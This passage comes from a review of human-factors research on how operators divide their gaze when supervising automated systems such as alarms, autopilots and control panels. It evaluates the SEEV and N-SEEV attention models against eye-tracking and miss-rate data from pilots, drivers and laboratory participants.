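The groups who looked less at the gauges also seem to have caught fewer of the failures that their alarm missed. Onnasch and colleagues published only the share of failures that the student and the alarm detected together, which was 90.7% for the worst alarm and 95.8% for the best. If the students dealt with every failure that the alarm announced, the published shares imply that they caught 70% of the unannounced failures with both the worst alarm and the 75% alarm, 46% with the 87.5% alarm, and 33% with the 93.75%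 alarm. The students with no alarm caught 73% of all failures.

The figure for the best alarm is very fragile because it covers only 39 unannounced failures, three for each student. It would rise from 33% to 63% if the students overlooked just 2% of the announced failures. But as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh would have predicted, the students with good alarms missed more of the unannounced failures. Eye tracking, which their study lacked, showed that these students also looked at the gauges less.

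They weren't necessarily complacent. The students with the best alarm still had the highest joint detection rate of the five groups, although the differences among the groups with alarms weren't significant. They also looked at the tracking task more than the others did, which is sensible when an alarm catches 15 of 16 failures. Oddly, none of the alarms clearly improved tracking or fuel management compared with having no alarm. Onnasch and colleagues suspect that the tracking task was so demanding that the students were already doing their best.

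### Three automated displays at once

In both these experiments the operator had one automated display. An operator with several could compare them and look most at the least reliable one. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, gave 96 people three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both low and high workload.

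Suppose the three displays differed only in reliability, and all the errors were misses. If people multiply expectancy by value, and reduce expectancy to the share of events that the automation misses, their gaze should split 60%, 30% and 10%. Adding expectancy and value, using the drone gauges' scores from the invented example, gives 40%, 33% and 28%. The participants spread their gaze about equally over the three displays throughout the experiment, and they didn't detect failures any better on one display than on another. Adding again comes closer than multiplying, but even adding predicts some difference in gaze between the displays.

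Foroughi and colleagues explain this with system-wide trust, the idea that people form one opinion of a whole system and apply it to every part. A modeller can represent this in SEEV by using one miss rate for all three displays, perhaps their average, which makes the scores equal.

An equal split doesn't prove that the participants trusted the displays equally, though. They may have looked at each in turn because that was simplest, or they may never have found out which display was worst. People learn that automation is unreliable by catching its mistakes, and these participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Someone who overlooks most of a display's misses will overestimate its reliability.

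If one of several alarms on a workstation is much worse than the others, operators may not check the gauges behind it as often as they need to, at least not without being told. The students in Onnasch's study did learn to watch the gauges behind a poor alarm, but they had only one alarm to learn about.

### When the automation almost never fails

The alarms discussed so far all failed often enough for an attentive operator to notice. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people spent 40 minutes supervising three automated search feeds that made no errors except one miss and one false alarm. The miss was caught by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%. This gap makes sense because a false alarm shows operators where to look, while they can catch a miss only if they are looking in the right place for some other reason.

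The participants who caught the failures spent more time looking at the centre feed than the others did, and moved their gaze to it significantly more often. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scanning pattern in the two minutes around it. That scanning may be a result of catching the false alarm rather than the reason they caught it, because the two minutes include time after the alarm, and someone who has just noticed something odd will probably start looking around for other problems.

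The study can't show whether people look less at near-perfect automation than at worse automation, because everyone had the same feeds. It does show that trust can diverge from the automation's actual reliability, since participants who missed the failures trusted the automation more afterwards, while those who caught them trusted it less. In the SEEV calculation, the raw data's expectancy would fall further after a failure for the first group and rise for the second.

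The 66% who overlooked the miss were not necessarily looking too little. Under most rules for optimal looking, a single missed event in 40 minutes justifies few checks or none, unless the miss has very serious consequences. In the high-stakes settings that Foroughi and colleagues have in mind, it does, and a person who occasionally checks a near-perfect system is poor protection against its rare failures. They argue for rethinking the operator's role in such systems.

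### Trust ratings and gaze

Reliability affects gaze through what the operator believes, so researchers can also ask people directly how much they trust the automation. In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in which participants rated an automated monitoring aid on three dimensions of trust. Performance-based trust is about how well the automation does its job, process-based trust is about how it works, and purpose-based trust is about what its designers made it for. Participants with higher performance-based trust looked less at the task the automation was monitoring, but neither of the other two dimensions had this relationship with gaze.

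That is roughly what SEEV's expectancy term requires. An operator who believes that an alarm catches nearly every failure has a reason to expect nothing new on the gauges. Understanding how the alarm works, or thinking that its designers meant well, gives the operator little reason to expect this unless it also changes their estimate of how often the alarm fails.

An earlier result seems to show the opposite. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) in which participants steered by hand while an automated aid helped them with a monitoring task. When the steering got harder, they trusted the aid less. If lower trust made people look more, they should have looked at the monitoring task more, but they looked at it less.

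The two findings are compatible, because harder steering can change gaze without involving trust. A harder steering task has a faster-moving cursor or needs more frequent corrections, which raises its expectancy and leaves every other display a smaller share of gaze. Suppose the steering display scores 6 and the monitored gauges score 2, so the gauges get 25% of gaze. If harder steering doubles the first score to 12 and distrust raises the second to 3, the gauges' share still drops to 20%. Among people doing the same task at the same difficulty, those who trust the aid more can still look at the gauges less.

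Trust may have fallen under the heavier load because people trust an aid less when they have little time to see it working. If so, gaze affects trust as well as being affected by it. A correlation between trust ratings and gaze, including the one in the meta-analysis, can't separate these two effects.

Similar evidence comes from driving. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), 34 people used a simulated self-driving car that sometimes handed control back to them. Drivers who trusted the car more looked more often and for longer at the displays inside it, especially at a tablet, and started looking at them sooner. They presumably looked less at the road, which is the raw data here. But the car used one of these displays to communicate with its driver, so some of the extra looking may have been to check on the automation.

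### Pilots with and without the autopilot

Airline cockpits offer a longer record than laboratories do, but unlike an alarm that monitors a gauge for the operator, an autopilot steers the aircraft while the crew still has to watch the instruments. In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, Sarter (2024) reviewed twenty eye-tracking studies of pilots for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The review found that pilots landing by hand spend more than half of their instrument-reading time on the attitude indicator, which shows how far the nose is up or down and how far the wings are tilted. When the autopilot flies the approach, they look less at the attitude indicator, altitude and heading, and more at the navigation display.

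So pilots do look less at some of the raw data, but this isn't good evidence that they do so because they trust the autopilot. A pilot steering by hand needs the attitude indicator to make each correction. Once the autopilot makes the corrections, the indicator is relevant to one fewer task. An autopilot may also hold the aircraft steadier than a person would, so the needles move less and have a lower bandwidth. Both changes reduce the gaze SEEV predicts, even for a pilot who doesn't trust the autopilot at all.

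*Effects of the automation level on gaze behavior*, by Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues, reports a more controlled comparison. Twenty Airbus A320 pilots flew approaches to Toulouse in a full flight simulator with the autopilot off. They flew one approach with a flight director, which shows the pilot what attitude to fly, and autothrust, which controls the speed; one with only the flight director; and one with neither. Each pilot served both as the pilot flying, who has the controls, and as the pilot monitoring, who watches and assists.

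The pilot flying looked less at the specific readings that each aid handled. With autothrust, they looked less at the speed and engine readings. With the flight director, they looked less at the indicators of how far the aircraft is from its path, and more at the attitude display, which shows the flight director's guidance. This shift is more specific than the equal split that Foroughi and colleagues found in the laboratory, probably because pilots know from training what each aid does, whereas the laboratory participants had to discover how reliable each display was.

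The pilot monitoring, by contrast, looked at the same things in the same proportions on all three approaches. SEEV can account for this. The aids do part of the pilot flying's job, so the readings become less relevant to that pilot. Neither aid does any monitoring, so the other pilot's tasks and the value of the readings for those tasks stay the same.

In another simulator study in Sarter's review, 19 first officers acted as the pilot monitoring, with the flight director on in half of the scenarios. During the final approach, they looked less at the main flight display when the flight director was on, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Mercier and colleagues found no effect. They divided the display into separate areas of interest, while this study treated it as one, but it isn't obvious why that would lead to different results. With only about twenty pilots in each study,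 either result could be due to chance.

The aids helped the A320 pilots. Average workload ratings rose from 24 with both aids to 44 with the flight director alone and 86 with neither, and five of the 20 pilots had to abandon the landing on approaches without aids. But Mercier and colleagues worry that a pilot who follows the guidance and no longer looks much at speed and path will be slow to notice when the guidance is wrong.

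Automation also gives pilots new things to look at. Modern airliners have flight mode annunciations, short labels at the top of the main flight display that show what the autopilot is doing, such as holding an altitude. Pilots look at these more on automated approaches than on manual ones, but still not much. In one study in Sarter's review, 20 Boeing 747 pilots spent 2.5% of a one-hour flight looking at them, and in another, Airbus A340 pilots spent 4.7%. Both groups looked far more at readings such as speed, altitude and attitude.

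Unlike the drone pilots with a good alarm, the crews direct most of their gaze at the raw data, even though automation is flying the aircraft. They seldom read the displays that show the automation's status. This preference is probably justified for most purposes. An altimeter shows a descent whether a person or an autopilot caused it. But it doesn't show which mode the autopilot is in, and therefore whether the aircraft will level off where the crew wants it to.

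## How closely do SEEV predictions match recorded gaze?

Researchers have mostly tested SEEV by comparing predicted and recorded percentage dwell times on a set of displays, without varying any alarm. The match has been very close in some simulators and non-existent in others, and it depends a good deal on how many areas of interest the researchers defined.

### Cockpits

*Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology* (Wickens, Goh and colleagues, 2003) describes a study of 12 pilots qualified to fly on instruments alone. The pilots flew a realistic simulation of a small aircraft while watching for other traffic outside and reading back messages from air traffic control. They received information about traffic and the flight by voice, on a display, or both. They did slightly better with voice than with the display, because the display made them look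 down into the cockpit, and getting both didn't help.

Wickens and colleagues took a gaze model from an earlier experiment that included only expectancy and value. The model accounted for 94% of the variance in how the pilots divided their gaze in one experiment and 90% in a second.

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. If dwell times on different displays range from 5% to 60%, a model that accounts for 94% of the variance explains nearly all of those differences. The proportion of variance accounted for is the square of the correlation, r, so 94% corresponds to a correlation of 0.97.

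Some studies report r and others report r², which makes their results look more alike than they are. In *NT-SEEV*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) compared SEEV's predictions with the gaze of pilots in a realistic simulator of an automated Boeing 747 and found a correlation of 0.85. That correlation accounts for 72% of the variance, well below the 94% for the small aircraft. The two studies differ in aircraft, tasks and displays, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the automation made the 747 pilots' gaze harder to predict.

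### Roads and intersections

Horrey, Wickens and Consalus applied SEEV to simulated driving in 2006, comparing head-up and head-down displays for an in-car task. According to Cassavaugh and colleagues, the model explained more than 90% of the variance, but it had only two areas of interest, the task display and the whole outside world. If these two areas cover all the driver's gaze, the share for one determines the share for the other, so each prediction is a single number. A good fit must then come from how that number changed between conditions. This is a fair test of whether drivers shift their gaze towards the task display when the model predicts they will, but it does not test what they look at on the road.

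Cassavaugh and colleagues recorded the gaze of eight drivers, each licensed for more than eight years, during a drive of about 17 minutes on a simulated 18 km road with seven intersections. The simple model described earlier, which has three areas (road ahead, dashboard, elsewhere), explained 75% of the variance in their gaze.

The researchers then divided the outside world into separate objects. They cut each intersection into seven periods of three seconds, three before it, one in it and three after it. In every period, each visible vehicle, sign and traffic light was its own area of interest, and "looking ahead" was another. If a vehicle overlapped the view ahead, a look at the overlap counted as a look at the vehicle. In one sample period, the products of relevance, priority and expectancy give these predictions:

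| Area | Product | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 12 | 50% |
| Looking ahead | 8 | 33% |
| Green traffic light | 3 | 13% |
| Speed limit sign | 1 | 4% |

This model explained 3.4% of the variance on average, and a model with random scores explained 6.2%. The average regression line sloped slightly downwards, so drivers looked a little less at the objects the model rated highly. On that line, a predicted share of 50% corresponds to a recorded share of about 1%.

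Cassavaugh and colleagues think the main problem was that nothing dangerous happened. A driver needs only one brief look to see that a crossing vehicle is no threat, and can then ignore it unless it changes course. The ratings came from other drivers, who had judged still pictures of the vehicles, all in the same scene and the same position. An ambulance about to hit the car would therefore get the same score as one driving away. Cassavaugh and colleagues recommend adding the threat a vehicle poses, judged from its position, heading and speed. Senders's check-reading model already worked roughly this way.

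The short periods probably hurt the fit too. SEEV predicts a long-run average, and a driver can make only about six to fifteen looks in three seconds. Even if the model were exactly right about the traffic light in the table, a driver who made ten independent looks would miss it about a quarter of the time. Chance can't explain the ambulance result, though, because a driver making that many looks would miss it in only about one period in a thousand if its true share were 50%.

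Value may still influence drivers despite this failure. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite evidence that drivers check the speedometer more often when they must prioritize keeping to a speed over following another car. The speedometer's importance changes little from minute to minute, while another vehicle's importance can change within a second.

### Air traffic control

A radar screen is more like the intersection than the cockpit because the things to watch move, appear and disappear. Schriver and Rantanen (2007), in *Evaluation of the SEEV Model of Visual Attention Allocation in ATC Applications*, considered whether the model could work for air traffic control. They thought SEEV was an attractive candidate and discussed uncertainty, time pressure and workload as obstacles. At the time, researchers had studied controllers' scanning much less than pilots'.

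The value of looking at two aircraft depends on how likely they are to come too close, which the controller has to estimate, and on how soon that would happen. The same pair may therefore deserve a glance now and constant watching in five minutes. A model with one value score per display can't represent either factor.

Workload could be included in the effort term, as in Cassavaugh and colleagues' definition. If heavy work subtracted 1 from the score of every window in the drone example, the scores would change from 6, 6 and 2 to 5, 5 and 1. The gauges' share would fall from 14.3% to 9.1%, and the shares of the two main windows would rise. The model would then predict that busy operators concentrate on the most important displays, which is plausible. But this prediction depends on subtracting effort. In a version that divides by effort, as DECISIVE does, doubling the effort for every window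 would not change the shares.

### What a high correlation can hide

Here are the reported fits on one scale:

| Test of SEEV | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft, first experiment | 0.97 | 94% |
| Small aircraft, second experiment | 0.95 | 90% |
| Boeing 747 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Car, two areas | above 0.95 | above 90% |
| Car, three areas | 0.87 | 75% |
| Intersections, many areas | near 0 | 3.4% |

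A correlation measures how closely the recorded shares follow a straight line when someone plots them against the predicted ones. The line can have any upward slope and start at any height, so the predictions can be much too extreme, or much too even, without lowering the correlation at all. Suppose a model makes these predictions for the drone station:

| | Camera image | Map | Message box | Gauges |
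|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Recorded | 37.5% | 27.5% | 20% | 15% |

The correlation is exactly 1 because each recorded share is 12.5% plus half the predicted share. But the pilot looks at the gauges for 90 seconds in every ten minutes, while the model predicted 30. Judging whether the pilot checks the raw data often enough requires the actual viewing time, which the correlation doesn't show.

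The three-area driving model has the same weakness. Multiplying expectancy by value predicts that drivers look at the road ahead 82% of the time, while adding them predicts 63%. The two sets of predictions correlate at more than 0.999, so both would correlate about equally well with the gaze data. A model with no ranks, which put 80% of gaze on the road and split the rest evenly, would do nearly as well. Most of the 75% may therefore reflect that drivers mainly watch the road.

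Averaging over people can flatter a model too. Imagine two drone pilots, one of whom spends 70% of the time on the camera image, 20% on the map and 10% on the gauges, while the other spends 20%, 70% and 10%. Their average is 45%, 45% and 10%. The invented scores from the worked example, which predict 42.9%, 42.9% and 14.3%, correlate perfectly with this average. They correlate at only 0.63 with either pilot. (Cassavaugh and colleagues fitted the intersection model to each driver separately and then averaged the fits, so its 3.4% is a harsher test than a fit to averaged gaze would have been.)

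Researchers can easily avoid these problems by reporting the average error in percentage points for each display, or by checking that the line has a slope near 1 and an intercept near zero. Either is more useful than a correlation to a designer deciding whether a gauge will get enough looks.

### Who chose the numbers?

A modeller who scores three displays on SEEV's four factors chooses twelve numbers. If the operator looks only at those displays, there are just two independent shares of gaze to explain, since the third follows from the other two. A modeller who adjusted the scores after seeing the data could therefore match almost any result, and the match would not be evidence of why people looked where they did.

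Overfitting probably doesn't explain SEEV's close match to recorded gaze in some studies. An expert can supply the ranking for the lowest ordinal algorithm before any gaze data are collected, which leaves the modeller little to adjust afterwards. The small-aircraft study provides stronger evidence, because its model came from a previous experiment and still explained 94% and then 90% of the variance in new data. A model overfitted to its first data set should have done much worse.

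However, the same laboratory ran the work on the same kind of task, so the results show only that the scores carry over between similar cockpits. Byrne and Kirlik's weights changed even between versions of the same dial task.

*Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces* (Steelman-Allen, 2011) builds a model on SEEV's framework and checks it against dwell times from a realistic flight simulator and data on how people detect alerts. The experimenter or a subject-matter expert set the parameters by rule of thumb, and the dissertation concludes that the model predicts accurately with them. Accurate predictions are more convincing when the parameters come from an expert who hasn't seen the gaze data, because an experimenter might unintentionally tune them to fit it.

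Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, used N-SEEV, the version of the model that covers noticing, to predict how often pilots missed unexpected events in 25 studies. They had developed N-SEEV on separate data, but they tailored its parameters to the conditions being compared.

Another check is to scramble the scores and see whether the fit gets worse. Horrey and colleagues did this for their driving model, and Cassavaugh and colleagues report that the fit dropped substantially, so the fit does depend on the scores. But random scores are a weak baseline when there are so few areas, because a random ranking of two areas puts the wrong one first half the time. A better baseline would be a guess any layperson could make, such as that drivers mostly watch the road.

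### Simpler and rival predictors

In the small-aircraft study, expectancy and value alone explained 94% of the variance, so salience and effort could have added at most 6 percentage points. Cassavaugh and colleagues also left out salience and effort. Some of SEEV's best-known results therefore test only two of the model's four factors. The other two do affect gaze in some tasks, as the dial arrangements showed for effort, but there is little evidence that they improve predictions for trained operators at a fixed workstation.

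*Supervisors’ Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy* (Bao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) presents a rival model for control rooms. Fourteen students supervised four air fans on a simulated control panel for a subway station during a fire. The fan speeds changed every second, and when one exceeded 80% of its rated speed, the student had one second to press the matching key. The students knew each fan's importance, a value between 0 and 1, and earned that many points for a correct response. An eye tracker recorded their gaze for five minutes.

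The model has only one input, the importance V of each display, and turns it into a score in two steps. The first is a fuzziness term, h(V) = −V ln V − (1 − V) ln(1 − V), which is largest at V = 0.5, where it is least clear whether a display matters. The second is −ln(1 − V), which rises slowly at first and then steeply as V gets close to 1. The display's score is

exp(h(V)) × −ln(1 − V)

and its share of gaze is its score divided by the total. For the most important fan, with V = 0.9, the two parts are 1.38 and 2.30, and the score is 3.19. The other three fans score 2.22, 0.66 and 0.15, so the first gets 3.19/6.21, or 51.3%.

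Bao and colleagues compared this model with an older one of the same family, by Matsui, which uses V in place of −ln(1 − V). They didn't test SEEV, but its prediction for their task is easy to work out. The four indicators were alike and all changed every second, so a modeller could reasonably give them the same expectancy and use their importance as value. Multiplying expectancy by value then gives shares proportional to importance. The last row instead adds an expectancy of 0.5 to each value.

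| | V = 0.1 | V = 0.3 | V = 0.7 | V = 0.9 | Correlation | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded gaze | 5.8% | 8.5% | 34.8% | 51.0% | | |
| Hybrid entropy | 2.4% | 10.6% | 35.7% | 51.3% | 0.998 | 1.7 |
| Matsui | 4.3% | 17.1% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 0.944 | 6.9 |
| SEEV, multiplying | 5% | 15% | 35% | 45% | 0.98 | 3.4 |
| SEEV, adding | 15% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 0.98 | 10.4 |

Matsui's model has a correlation of 0.944, higher than SEEV's in the 747. But it puts the two most important fans in the wrong order and gives the top one 38.6% of gaze, when the students gave it 51.0%. The additive and multiplicative versions of SEEV have identical correlations, although the additive version is about three times as far from the recorded gaze. Multiplying did not do better in the dial experiments, and its advantage here depends on the expectancy of 0.5. A smaller value would narrow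 the gap.

The hybrid-entropy model is the most accurate of the four, and its correlation of 0.998 is statistically significant even with only four points, but it had some advantages in this test. Bao and colleagues proposed the −ln(1 − V) step in the same paper that tested it, on a single set of four importance values. The students also knew those exact values and earned points according to them, whereas in a real control room the modeller would have to guess how the supervisors rank the displays.

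The model also leaves out most of what SEEV includes. It has no term for bandwidth or effort, so it predicts as much gaze for a fan that rarely changes speed as for an erratic one of the same importance. A display with an importance of exactly 1 would get all the gaze. Bao and colleagues regard this as a virtue because nobody can risk missing something absolutely important, but a supervisor with one vital display and three useful ones would surely glance at the others. The idea may be more useful inside SEEV, for converting an expert's importance ratings into value scores. Recorded gaze rises faster than importance at the top of the scale, which plain ranks can't capture.

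### The missing variable

None of these correlations comes from comparing more and less reliable automation. The 747 pilots had automation, but their correlation of 0.85 describes how they divided their gaze among displays, and it can't show how they would have divided it with an autopilot they trusted less.

The drone experiment varied the alarm's reliability, and its data show that a correlation can fail to reveal whether a model accounts for that change. The multiplying version of the worked example, with the gauges' expectancy reduced for each alarm's miss rate, predicts twelve shares, one for each of three windows in each of four groups of pilots. Their correlation with the twelve recorded dwell times (leaving out the message box) is 0.88, slightly higher than SEEV's in the 747. The correlation is also 0.88 if the modeller ignores the alarm and predicts 42.9%, 42.9% and 14.3% for every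 group.

Both versions do well because every group looked at the gauges much less than at the camera image and the map. This difference accounts for most of the variance, and the effect of the alarm is small by comparison. On the gauges alone, across the four groups, the version that includes the alarm has a correlation of only 0.41, and adding expectancy and value instead of multiplying them gives the same figure. The average error on the gauges is 7.6 percentage points for the version that includes the alarm and 4.3 for the version that ignores it. The version that ignores the alarm is closer mainly because it doesn't predict that pilots with a miss-prone alarm will nearly stop looking at the gauges.

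Researchers would have to correlate predicted and recorded gaze for one display across many levels of reliability to test whether SEEV accounts for trust. The drone experiment provides only four numbers for the gauges, which a modeller could fit by adjusting a few scores without learning much.

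## Can the models predict which events go unnoticed?

Percentage dwell time is an average over many minutes, but an operator can get into trouble by missing a single change. In an airliner, many such changes appear in the flight mode annunciations, labels that crews seldom read. If the autopilot switches to a mode in which it won't start the descent, the first sign may be a change of a few letters in these labels.

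In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randy Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of how well pilots monitor these labels. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk from early in the project, Mumaw (2000) gives two reasons for concern. Pilots select modes on one panel and read the active mode on another, and the automation sometimes changes modes without any action by the pilot.

The 20 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each flew for an hour in a simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the other pilot. Air traffic control kept changing the plan, so the pilots had to keep setting up the automation again. One change of cruising altitude put the autopilot into a mode that would not start the planned descent unless the pilot took an extra step. Three times, the researchers also made the display show a mode that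 was inappropriate for that point in the flight, without changing what the aircraft did.

According to Sarter, the 747 pilots' glances at the annunciations lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. The pilots spent only 2.5% of the flight looking at the annunciations, so they must have glanced at them about once every 16 seconds. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each of the false labels, but only one pilot, on one occasion, realised that a label was wrong. The pilots also often failed to check modes they had selected themselves, or to notice modes the autopilot had selected.

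Their habit of watching speed, altitude and attitude couldn't help them with the false labels, because the raw data were normal. But pilots can miss abnormal raw data too. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007), 12 airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches by setting the angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter triggered the mode that controls vertical speed instead, and the aircraft began to descend too fast. Ten pilots didn't detect this before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path.

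### From a scanning pattern to a miss rate

N-SEEV, the version of SEEV that covers noticing, starts with SEEV's simulated eye scanning the cockpit. Each display has a value and a bandwidth between 0 and 1. Wickens and colleagues assume two fixations a second. The scanning continues until an event appears, such as a new label on the flight display or another aircraft on the runway.

The modeller gives the program pictures of the cockpit before and after the event. The program uses Itti and Koch's salience model, with an addition for changes, to calculate how much the changed spot stands out. It also accounts for where the eye is at that moment. A change close to the current fixation will probably attract one of the next few looks, while the same change on the far side of the cockpit may attract none. The eye may also land on the event during ordinary scanning, because the place where it appears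 has its own value and bandwidth.

The program then counts fixations until the eye reaches the event. If the eye hasn't reached it after 15 fixations (7.5 seconds), the run counts as a miss. The result of one run depends on where the eye was when the event appeared, so the modeller repeats the run 1,000 times. The predicted miss rate is the share of runs that end in a miss.

In *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*, Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010) simulated a dull grey shape appearing above the front window, where the pilot expected nothing. That spot received 3% of the simulated gaze. If each of the 15 fixations in a run had an independent 3% chance of landing there, the model would miss the event in 0.97¹⁵, or 63%, of runs. It actually missed the event in 39% of runs, which corresponds to a chance of about 6% per fixation.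 So the salience of the change roughly doubled the chance that each fixation would find it.

This version of N-SEEV has no separate term for effort. Gore and colleagues argue that the loss of salience with distance from the pilot's point of gaze partly accounts for it, and that pilots don't seem to let effort limit their scanning much. They represent mental workload by shrinking the field of view when the pilot has a difficult problem to think about, so that an event has to be closer to the point of gaze to attract a look.

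N-SEEV treats a look at the event as noticing it. In the 747 study, it would therefore count 10 to 12 pilots as having noticed each false label, although at most one understood that anything was wrong. Some of the others may have seen that the label had changed and accepted it. The model cannot represent this because it predicts only whether pilots look at the event.

### Choosing the time limit

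The first test of the model's noticing part used an experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004), in which people watched for changes in simulated mode annunciations. The changes varied in salience, and the surrounding displays varied in clutter and layout. Wickens and colleagues report correlations above 0.95 between the model and the data across conditions, both for how quickly and for how accurately people noticed changes. The scanning part had already matched the 747 pilots' dwell times with a correlation of 0.85.

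These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the modellers ran N-SEEV repeatedly to find the settings that best matched this experiment. One of those settings was the 7.5-second limit, which Wickens and colleagues acknowledge had no firm basis apart from its fit to the data. They also tried a limit of 20 fixations, or 10 seconds. This fit shows that the model can reproduce the pattern of results, but not that it would have predicted it.

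The limit has a large effect on the predicted miss rate. With the 6% chance per fixation from the example, extending the limit from 7.5 to 10 seconds lowers the miss rate from 39% to about 28%. With no limit, the eye would eventually reach every event. The choice of limit matters a great deal to someone who needs to know how many alerts pilots will miss. It matters little to a designer who wants to know which of two alerts is easier to miss, since a longer limit lowers both rates and will usually leave them in the same order.

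Sarter's review of eye-tracking studies provides some independent evidence on the limit. Pilots check most mode changes within 10 seconds and tend to miss those they haven't looked at within 20. This supports the idea of a limit but suggests that 7.5 seconds may be too short for mode changes. In one of the studies, pilots never looked at 40% of the mode changes.

### Testing the model on 25 studies

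To test the model on more realistic events, Wickens and colleagues collected 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators met something unexpected, such as an aircraft on the runway, a radio tower in the flight path, a warning light or a severe weather alert. They pooled the events across studies, so larger studies carried more weight. Pilots missed 32% of the events overall. The miss rate was lowest while taxiing, at 20%, and was 39% on approach and 47% in cruise.

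They called the first or only unexpected event in an experiment a "black swan" and later ones "gray swans". A pilot who has already had one system fail may not specifically expect a different kind of failure, but knows that the experimenters cause failures.

They then ran simulations to compare first events with later ones, events outside the window with events in the cockpit, and flying with and without a highway-in-the-sky display. This display draws the planned route as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through, and tends to hold the pilot's gaze. To represent it, the modellers raised both the value and the bandwidth of the attitude display to 1. The simulated eye then spent 35% of its time there instead of 21%, and its time on the outside view fell from 20% to 10%. The 10% is close to what an eye tracker had recorded from pilots with such a display.

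| Event | Observed miss rate | Predicted miss rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, first event | 50% | 39% | −11 |
| Outside, later event | 23% | 29% | +6 |
| In the cockpit, later event | 41% | 48% | +7 |
| Outside, first event, with tunnel display | 55% | 41% | −14 |
| Outside, first event, without tunnel display | 33% | 28% | −5 |

Wickens and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 over six conditions, with every prediction within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. The table has five rows because later events outside the window appear in two comparisons. Counting these events once lowers the correlation to 0.67. Even with six points, the correlation is only marginally significant, at about p = .10 on a two-tailed test.

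The model's errors average 8.2 percentage points across the six conditions. Always guessing the overall miss rate of 32% would give an average error of 11.5 points, so the model does only somewhat better. Its clearest success is predicting the direction of all three effects correctly.

The test also somewhat favoured the model, because the modellers chose comparisons that N-SEEV's settings could represent. They left out the well-established finding that a head-up display, which projects flight information onto the pilot's view ahead, makes pilots miss more events outside (36%, compared with 27% without it). Gore and colleagues attribute this to clutter masking the event, which the model can't represent.

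The modellers also chose some settings after seeing the results. They set the bandwidth for a later event to 0.2, which gave a predicted miss rate of 29%, because it fitted the data better than 0.1, which gave 34%. They also chose a limit of 15 fixations over 20 partly because of these same data. The prediction was therefore not blind, though they had fixed most of the model's other settings using earlier data.

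Gore and colleagues assumed that most of the 25 studies used light aircraft with little automation, so they set the value and bandwidth of the mode annunciator and the other automation displays to zero. The comparison with the 25 studies therefore tests how well N-SEEV predicts noticing in a conventional cockpit. The evidence that it predicts noticing of automation mode changes still comes mainly from the laboratory data of Nikolic and colleagues.

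### The first failure

N-SEEV is least accurate at predicting how much more often pilots miss first events than later ones. For events outside the window, pilots missed 50% of first events and 23% of later ones, a gap of 27 points, but the model predicted a gap of only 10 points.

Part of the discrepancy may come from how the studies were grouped, because more of the studies of first events used a tunnel display, which makes pilots miss things outside. Wickens and colleagues also suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because the pilot hasn't considered that anything could go wrong until it happens, and then starts to look out for even rare failures.

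The model can't represent such a jump, since it only lowers the event's bandwidth from 0.2 to 0. N-SEEV adds expectancy to value, so the place where the event will appear still attracts some gaze even when the pilot expects nothing there. It got 3% of the simulated gaze at a bandwidth of 0, compared with 4.5% at 0.2.

If the model multiplied expectancy by value instead, the place would lose that attraction completely, and only the event's salience could draw the eye. Salience accounted for about 3 of the 6 percentage points per fixation in the example above, so the predicted miss rate would be roughly 60%, which is too high, whereas the additive version's rate is too low. Wickens and colleagues propose a less drastic change, in which the drop from a small expectancy to none has a larger effect than an equal drop higher up the scale. They compare this with prospect theory, in which people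 don't weigh very small probabilities in proportion to their size.

An operator who has never seen an alarm fail is in the same position as a pilot before the first event. A modeller who represents trust by gradually lowering expectancy may underestimate how often the operator will miss the alarm's first failure. Using data collected after several failures may lead to the same underestimate, because by then the operator knows that the alarm can fail.

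The experiments on imperfect alarms are of limited help here. The drone pilots with imperfect alarms and the students in Onnasch's study knew from the start that their alarm would make mistakes, so even the first failure it missed wasn't wholly unexpected. Foroughi's study of near-perfect automation comes closer to testing an unexpected failure. About two thirds of its participants overlooked the only failure that the automation missed.

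However, the 25 studies show no first-event effect for events inside the cockpit, where pilots missed 41% of first events and 41% of later ones. This is arguably the more relevant comparison, because automation failures usually show up on an instrument. Wickens and colleagues found the result surprising and suspect that other differences between the studies cancelled out the effect. That is plausible given how the studies varied, but the evidence for a special first-failure effect still comes from events outside the window, such as blocked runways.

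Researchers could settle this by having operators work for a long time with an alarm that never fails, then making it miss one event without warning them that it might. Each participant would supply only one first failure, so if around 50% of operators miss the event, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 participants.

### Where to put an alert

N-SEEV can also compare alerts before anyone builds them. In Gore and colleagues' model runs, an event's position affected its predicted miss rate far more than its colour did. The predicted miss rate for a dull event was 22% next to the attitude display, where pilots look most, and 57% low down between two displays that they seldom use. Making the event next to the attitude display amber or red reduced the rate only to 18%.

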